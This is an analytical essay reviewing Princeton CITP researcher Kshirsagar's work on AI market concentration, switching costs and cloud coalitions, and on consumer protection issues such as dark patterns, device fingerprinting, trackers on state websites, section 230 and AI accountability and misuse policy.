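- **Models level off and switching is hard.** Customers stay with the early leaders even when rivals offer something cheaper or better. Kshirsagar and Chen considered this the most likely outcome and the most harmful.
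- **Models level off and switching is easy.** The early spending turns out to be wasteful, but new companies can still compete.

They dismissed the first scenario because they believed progress was slowing, but capabilities kept rising quickly through 2026. Benjamin Todd wrote in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

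That undermines Kshirsagar and Chen's main conclusion by their own reasoning. They wrote that if models kept improving, "model quality determines outcomes regardless of integration depth". Low early prices would then not be enough to shut out a rival with a better model. Their concern about concentration still applies, because few companies can afford to keep building leading models, as does their question about how long investors will pay for it.

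They also expected customers to stay in this scenario, since leaving would mean accepting a worse model. That assumes the same company stays ahead. Each change of leader gives customers a reason to reconsider, and Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

The second scenario could still apply to part of the market. Many businesses use AI for routine work such as sorting invoices, which may not need the newest model. These customers care more about price and the cost of switching providers than about further improvements in quality.

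Kshirsagar and Chen give little evidence on how hard it is for customers to switch providers. They say that multi-year contracts with penalties are standard, but give no figures for the length of the contracts or the size of the penalties when comparing the scenarios. They also say there is no strong movement towards common standards, although they note that many providers already support OpenAI's format for connecting software to a model.

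### Who keeps the gains

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar next considered who benefits if AI makes businesses more productive, comparing AI with railroads, electricity and telecom. In each case investors built too much, many lost money, and ownership then became concentrated, but most of the benefits went to the people who used the infrastructure. Farmers near a railroad could specialise in the best crops for distant markets, and factories with electric motors could rearrange their machines to work more efficiently.

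He identified three limits that kept the owners from taking these gains for themselves, and argued that AI providers escape all three.

| Industry | How owners charged | What they could see | Whether they could enter customers' businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | By weight and distance, under rules that eventually limited rates | Shipping volumes, but not which farms were most profitable | Farming needed different skills, and regulators blocked expansion |
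| Electricity | By kilowatt-hour, at regulated rates | Total use, but not which processes were most valuable | Manufacturing needed different skills |
| Telecom | By subscription or amount of data | Little about which online services were succeeding | Technical and regulatory obstacles, and some failed attempts |
| Generative AI | By token (a small piece of text), without rate regulation | The number and type of requests | Providers already sell competing software |

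In discussing pricing, Kshirsagar's post says that AI providers "do have common carrier obligations", meaning duties to serve all customers on fair terms, like those imposed on railroads. This appears to be a slip for "do not", which his argument requires.

Pricing is also the weakest part of the comparison. Charging by the token is much like charging by the kilowatt-hour, because customers pay the same rate whether their products are brilliant or poor. A provider can take a large share of its customers' gains only if it can keep that rate well above cost. Regulators stopped many railroads and utilities from doing this because their customers had nowhere else to go, but competition can also hold rates down. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI's best model cost $10 per million input tokens in early 2025, and its better successor cost $1.25 that August.

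Kshirsagar shows that AI providers could learn which applications are succeeding, but he gives no example of one using that information to copy a customer's product. His argument that providers could enter their customers' markets is stronger, because Microsoft and Google already sell office software while supplying AI to companies that compete with it. He adds that a business renting a model depends on its supplier more than Netflix depended on Amazon's servers, because the model supplies part of the logic that Netflix wrote itself.

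Kshirsagar sees two likely outcomes, both bad for users. Either the cloud companies extract enough money to justify their spending, or the boom collapses and leaves behind chips too old to help new competitors. He gives less attention to a third possibility, in which providers earn large revenues but competition keeps their margins thin. Goldstein and Salib sketch such a future, in which most of the gains would go to users.

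### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Some scholars think AI is heading toward natural monopoly because training a model costs a lot and answering one more question costs little.

Goldstein and Salib disagree. They estimate that training a leading model may cost around $1 billion and answering its users about $5 billion, while the business brings in more than $10 billion. Training is therefore a modest part of the total, and the market can support several companies. Competitors can also follow quickly, because doubling a model's performance takes vastly more computing power, so a company that spends much less can still come close. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. They add that some market power may be useful, because the prospect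 of high profits encourages companies to innovate.

This is a good case against a monopoly in models, but Kshirsagar wasn't predicting one. He too expected models to become cheap and interchangeable, and thought power would come from controlling the cloud, the route to customers and the software they already use. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the connections between these layers out of their analysis. A company can also monopolise a market that isn't a natural monopoly, for instance through exclusive contracts.

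### The coalitions in 2026

Kshirsagar described AI developers as junior partners in coalitions led by cloud companies, with OpenAI in Microsoft's coalition and Anthropic in Amazon's. These coalitions were never exclusive. Kshirsagar himself noted that Google had invested about $2 billion in Anthropic, and that OpenAI, supposedly dependent on Microsoft's cloud, had also signed large contracts with CoreWeave.

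The ties have since loosened. Later in October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In February 2026, Amazon, Anthropic's main backer, joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI.

Anthropic then went public in November 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market listing ever. Raising that much from the public makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon's money, but it still needs enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can supply.

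Kshirsagar's picture of separate, closed coalitions now looks wrong, but his concern about dependence on a few cloud companies still looks reasonable. Overlapping investments could even weaken competition if the same companies profit whichever developer wins.

Cheap Chinese models are a more direct challenge to his argument. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using them. Because the models are open-weight, a company can run them on any suitable computers and isn't tied to their developer. That limits how much OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for similar work. But the committee chairmen warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years, and if they are right, companies can become locked in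 even to free models.

### Common standards and open models

Kshirsagar and Chen want competition authorities to promote standards that make it easier to change suppliers. A standard interface would let a company switch models without rewriting its software, and would also cover fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), testing and monitoring. Providers would have to let customers export their data in a common format. Shared security standards would reduce the need to repeat certifications for each cloud.

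The companies may object that standards would hold back innovation. Kshirsagar and Chen reply that email and payment systems have common standards and still improved, because the standards covered how systems connect, not how each one works inside. They also argue for acting early, since restoring competition is much harder after customers are locked in, as the Google case shows.

Common interfaces are probably the easiest measure to achieve, but they would remove only some of the work of switching suppliers. Two models can accept the same request and give different answers, so a company that switched would still have to retest its product. Exporting data would help a customer that had fine-tuned a model, but the customer would have to repeat the training with its new supplier. For many businesses, shared security standards and shorter contracts might help more.

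Kshirsagar also proposes supporting open-weight models, including through public access to computing power. He hopes they will spread the gains from AI more widely and remain useful if the boom collapses. Unlike chips, model weights don't wear out, and anyone with a copy can keep improving them. But running them still costs money, and many businesses would rent the computers from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Open models therefore do more to limit the power of model developers than the power of these cloud companies.

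## Consumer protection and advice to regulators

Kshirsagar's competition arguments are about whole markets, but much of his work with Princeton colleagues is about how companies and governments treat individuals online. His website lists protecting consumers from exploitation by online services first among his research questions.

### Dark patterns

The clinic met with the FTC in 2019 to discuss dark patterns. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), an article Kshirsagar co-wrote, gives several examples. TurboTax, a tax-filing service, hid the free version that the US government required it to offer people on low incomes. Facebook asked users for phone numbers to make their logins more secure, then used the numbers to target advertising.

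In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) reviewed the research on dark patterns and found no single definition of the term and no single concern behind it. A definition that covered every design that steers people's choices would include almost any successful advertisement. They proposed judging designs by the kind of harm they do, and testing for that harm instead of relying on a critic's opinion. The table lists their four concerns, with an example of how a researcher might measure each.

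| Concern | Typical harm | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual welfare | Lost money, privacy, time or attention | Give some users the design and others a neutral version, then compare what they spend or disclose |
| Collective welfare | Weaker competition, unclear prices, less trust in markets | Compare how often shoppers find the cheapest offer when sellers hide fees and when they don't |
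| Regulatory objectives | Consent that falls short of what a law requires | Test whether users understood what they agreed to |
| Individual autonomy | Choices that people did not really make for themselves | Ask users later whether they got what they wanted |

US consumer law deals best with the first of these. In the Facebook case, someone who gives a phone number to secure an account would reasonably assume the company is collecting it for that purpose. The hidden use matters if some people would have refused to give their number if they had known about it. These facts make a good deception claim, and the FTC included it in a wider privacy case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

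Unfairness would be harder to prove because the FTC would have to show substantial injury, and a better-targeted advertisement does most people little harm. The rest of the test would be easier to meet, since users could not avoid a use they did not know about and the extra security did not depend on the advertising. TurboTax's conduct fits the unfairness test better, because people paid for something they could have gotten for free.

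### Device fingerprinting

Advertisers have long followed people around the web with cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device. Browsers now block many of them. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026), a briefing for regulators by Kshirsagar, Nguyen and three colleagues, explains how companies can recognise a device without storing anything on it:

1. A website or app runs code that often comes from an outside advertising or security company.
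2. The code collects details such as the screen resolution, time zone, language and installed fonts. It may also draw invisible text and shapes and read back the pixels, which differ slightly between devices because of their graphics hardware and software.
3. The company combines these details into an identifier and keeps it on its own servers.
4. When the device visits another site or app that uses the same company's code, the details produce the same identifier, and the company can link the two visits.

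Clearing cookies makes no difference, since the device still has the same screen, fonts and graphics chip.

The authors probably overstate how distinctive these fingerprints are. They cite a test site run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, where 83.6% of browsers had unique fingerprints. But people who visit a site to test their privacy are not typical users. They also cite Gómez-Boix and colleagues' *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018) as confirmation, but that study examined about two million fingerprints from a popular French website and found that only about a third were unique.

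Companies can make up for weak fingerprints through "identifier bridging". When someone logs in to an app, the code records the fingerprint with a scrambled version of the person's email address. If the same fingerprint later appears in a private browsing window, the company can connect that visit to the email address.

Nguyen and Kshirsagar argue in *New Technical Briefing* that fingerprinting defeats the usual approach to online privacy, in which companies disclose what they do and users accept or refuse. Most iPhone users tap "Ask App Not to Track", but code inside the app can still examine the device.

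The briefing goes too far in stating that users have no meaningful way to opt out. It also explains that California requires businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that opts a user out, and that the signal should apply to fingerprinting as well. Compliance is harder to check for fingerprinting than for cookies. Anyone with the right software can see whether a website has set a cookie, but outsiders cannot see what a company does with a fingerprint on its own servers.

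The authors suggest that overriding people's choices in this way may be both deceptive and unfair. Deception is easiest to prove against a company that offered its own opt-out and then ignored it. If the only promise came from Apple or a browser maker, the tracking company may have made no false statement. Unfairness may then be the better claim, because people can hardly avoid tracking they cannot see. The injury is again hard to measure, though.

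British regulators have a more direct rule. The Information Commissioner's Office requires consent for fingerprinting, as it does for cookies, because the code accesses information on the user's device. When Google announced in December 2024 that it would allow fingerprinting in its advertising products, the office called the decision "irresponsible". Google had written in 2019 that the practice "subverts user choice and is wrong".

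A complete ban on fingerprinting would make it harder for banks and shops to detect fraud. Nguyen and Kshirsagar are concerned that companies collect data for security and then reuse it for advertising or pricing, much as Facebook did with phone numbers. A rule limiting companies to using data for its stated purpose would address this, but to enforce it, regulators would need to see how companies use the data internally.

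The briefing therefore lists what investigators can ask for, including internal figures on how many anonymous fingerprints a company has matched to real email addresses and any discussion of tracking people after browsers block cookies. New York built much of its case against Charter on internal documents of this kind.

According to Georgetown Law's briefing, investigators should also ask whether a company uses fingerprints to change prices. Kshirsagar does not appear to have written at length about algorithmic or personalised pricing. He did not write the clinic's 2024 call for transparency from rideshare platforms, which CITP credits to Varun Nagaraj Rao, Samantha Dalal, Dana Calacci and Andrés Monroy-Hernández.

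### Trackers on government websites

Yash Parikh found the TikTok trackers on Missouri's Covid website with Blacklight, a tool that lists the trackers on a web page. The journalist Surya Mattu, who later joined CITP, had created Blacklight using software developed at CITP. Parikh and Kshirsagar reported in *States Sending Data to TikTok from Government Websites Despite Concerns* that TikTok had three advertising cookies on the site. Each lasted more than a year, so TikTok could recognise returning visitors. Visiting a site for finding vaccines and tests can itself reveal something about a person's health, though the finding doesn't show that TikTok saw anyone's medical records.

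They thought Missouri might not have known about the trackers. Web developers often reuse commercial designs with built-in trackers. The security firm Feroot found TikTok trackers on 30 state government websites in 27 states in early 2023, according to TechRadar's *TikTok trackers found on multiple US government websites*. Maryland and Utah removed theirs after the Wall Street Journal contacted them. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *TikTok data trackers installed on state government websites, review finds*, TikTok said it instructed advertisers in its terms not to share certain data.

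Parikh and Kshirsagar recommended that states inspect their own websites and remove all marketing trackers. This is more practical than a lawsuit, since consumer protection law applies mainly to businesses, and safer than relying on TikTok to discard sensitive data. In 2026 Mattu and two Bloomberg colleagues reported that state healthcare sites were still sharing private data. According to FlowingData's *state healthcare sites sending data to tech companies* (2026), TikTok's filter on Washington's health insurance exchange hid words on a preset list, such as "Asian" and "Muslim", but let other sensitive terms through.

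### Recommendation systems and *Gonzalez v. Google*

Before a court considers whether an online platform has treated people unlawfully, it may have to decide whether the platform can be sued at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, families of people killed in terrorist attacks in Paris argued that YouTube had helped the Islamic State find recruits by recommending the group's videos. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims under section 230, reasoning that YouTube's system, like a search engine, selected videos in response to what users did.

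The clinic filed a Supreme Court brief in December 2022 that supported neither side. Brazzell and Kshirsagar (2022) wrote in *CITP Tech Clinic Files Amicus Brief In Gonzalez v. Google Case* that the clinic used the brief to explain how recommendation systems work and how much more control platforms had over what people saw than in 1996. The clinic also warned that the appeals court's approach could protect a platform that distributed content in a discriminatory way or improperly demoted other people's content.

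Although the clinic called its position neutral, these warnings point towards narrower immunity. But platforms rank far more material than they can review, and if narrower immunity made them liable for each recommendation, they might stop showing lawful posts that looked risky. In May 2023 the Supreme Court declined to interpret section 230 because the families' claims seemed likely to fail anyway under its ruling in a similar case against Twitter.

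### Checking that AI systems work

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on technology policy, asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Kshirsagar and eight colleagues replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). They argued that many existing checks test for bias, but regulators also need to know whether a system works as intended.

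Their main example was "predictive optimization", in which software predicts what a person will do and an organisation uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. Its users include courts and child welfare agencies. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but two of the nine, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had found serious flaws in them in research with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas.

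Published test results can also mislead. One cause is "data leakage", in which developers test a model on some of the data they used to train it, as if a student had seen the exam questions in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected hundreds of scientific papers across dozens of fields.

The group wanted the NTIA to support a body that would set standards for AI audits, as the accounting profession has for financial ones. Developers of predictive systems would have to answer a set list of questions before anyone used the systems. Approved researchers could query a system and study its answers, and individuals could export their own data and have someone they trust examine it. Government systems would have to meet a higher standard, which agencies could enforce by requiring outside assessments of the AI they buy.

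The purchasing proposal is the easiest to carry out, because an agency can refuse to buy a system that its developer won't let outsiders test. A general audit standard would take longer because, as the group acknowledged, experts do not yet agree on what an AI "audit" involves. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare a company's accounts with detailed rules.

The NTIA, which could only advise, published its final report in March 2024 and recommended independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems and stronger requirements for government suppliers. Both recommendations are close to what the clinic wanted, but its comment was one of nearly 1,500 that the agency received, according to Princeton CITP's *CITP Comments on AI Accountability*.

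### Misuse of AI models

The following year the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, drafted guidelines on how developers should prevent the misuse of powerful models. Kshirsagar and three colleagues responded in Princeton CITP's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024).

They argued that the draft focused too much on models by themselves. A model that can describe hacking techniques is less dangerous than an AI agent that can find a software flaw, exploit it and adapt when the first attempt fails. They wanted developers to test for such agents and to release the testing tools so that others could check the results. Models now routinely work as agents, so this advice has held up well.

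Kshirsagar and his colleagues also wanted more protection where attacks happen. Developers could give the makers of critical software early access to new models, so that the makers could fix flaws before attackers found them. Social media companies could get tools for detecting AI-generated text. The researchers accepted that skilled attackers could avoid detection by using open-weight models, but expected the tools to catch less skilled attackers.

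Finally, they proposed judging each release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other technology. If a new model gives an attacker little extra help, withholding it achieves little, and money may be better spent on defences. This standard makes Kshirsagar's support for open-weight models easier to defend, because only the harm added by one more open model counts.

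This test can miss risk that accumulates through small increases. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5%, the total increase is 63%, even though each one looks minor. Kshirsagar and his colleagues recommended updating the comparison as more capable models come out, which makes it more accurate but also raises the baseline. A regulator using marginal risk would therefore also need a limit on total risk.

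The institute published a second draft in January 2025 with more guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). This change is consistent with the clinic's advice to look beyond model developers, but other groups had also commented.

### Acting before harm occurs

The main objection to relying on existing consumer law is that it usually takes effect after the harm has occurred. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, reviewed how the law applied to AI in areas such as housing, lending and insurance. They found that general bans on unfair and deceptive practices could cover many harms but did not require companies to audit their systems or assess the risks beforehand. For example, neither federal nor state law required insurers to test whether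 the AI they used to set prices or review claims was accurate.

The FTC can, however, act against a practice that is likely to mislead or injure people, without waiting for victims. It still has to discover the practice first, and cases are slow. New York reached a settlement with Time Warner Cable more than three years after it began investigating the company.

Some of Kshirsagar's work could help regulators act earlier. Tools such as Blacklight and the questions in the fingerprinting briefing help investigators find problems sooner, and the checks that the clinic proposed to the NTIA would take place before a system went into use. The clinic has also supported binding rules. Princeton CITP's *Safeguards Rule, 16 CFR part 314, Project No. P145407* (2019) supported the FTC's plan to strengthen data security requirements for financial institutions, and the FTC adopted a stricter rule in 2021.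 Under such a rule, a mortgage broker can be in violation for leaving customers' data unprotected, even if no one has stolen it.

General privacy rules have proved much harder to make. In 2022 the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* invited evidence on how common harmful practices were in "commercial surveillance", its term for the business of collecting and profiting from people's data, and whether new rules should address them. Kshirsagar and seven colleagues submitted comments that November. Future of Privacy Forum's *Record Set* pointed out that the proposal was a marked change from the FTC's usual case-by-case approach. But in June 2024, Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to FTC on Privacy Protections* (2024) was still urging the FTC to publish a draft rule.

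Existing law is therefore likely to remain important, if only because it is already in force. It works best against false promises and clear financial losses, and is much weaker when software makes an inaccurate prediction about someone who never bought it and may not know it exists.

### Spreading AI and "public AI"

Kshirsagar also wants governments to help more people benefit from AI. In 2025, researchers from CITP and Princeton's AI Lab sent the National Science Foundation comments on the federal plan for AI research. Kshirsagar presented their position in a post titled *Why Should the National R&D Strategy Prioritize Diffusion Over Innovation?* Diffusion means the spread of a technology into everyday use.

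There is a good economic case for public funding to spread the use of AI. Private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so public money might achieve more by helping schools, hospitals and small firms use it well. This also fits Kshirsagar's account of railroads and electricity, in which most of the gains came from farmers and factories changing how they worked. But companies have strong reasons to promote their own products, while few will pay for basic research that anyone can use. Public funding for diffusion therefore makes most sense for needs that companies neglect, such as independent testing or training for small public agencies.

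That summer more than 120 policymakers, researchers and government leaders met at Princeton to discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Kshirsagar and Sophie Luskin wrote the conference report, which he introduced as lessons from state leaders on the promise of "public AI".

Faster adoption could worsen the lock-in that Kshirsagar warns about, because more organisations would come to depend on a few suppliers before switching became easy. State agencies would be among them, but they have more bargaining power than most small firms and could insist on outside testing, data export and short contracts before they sign.
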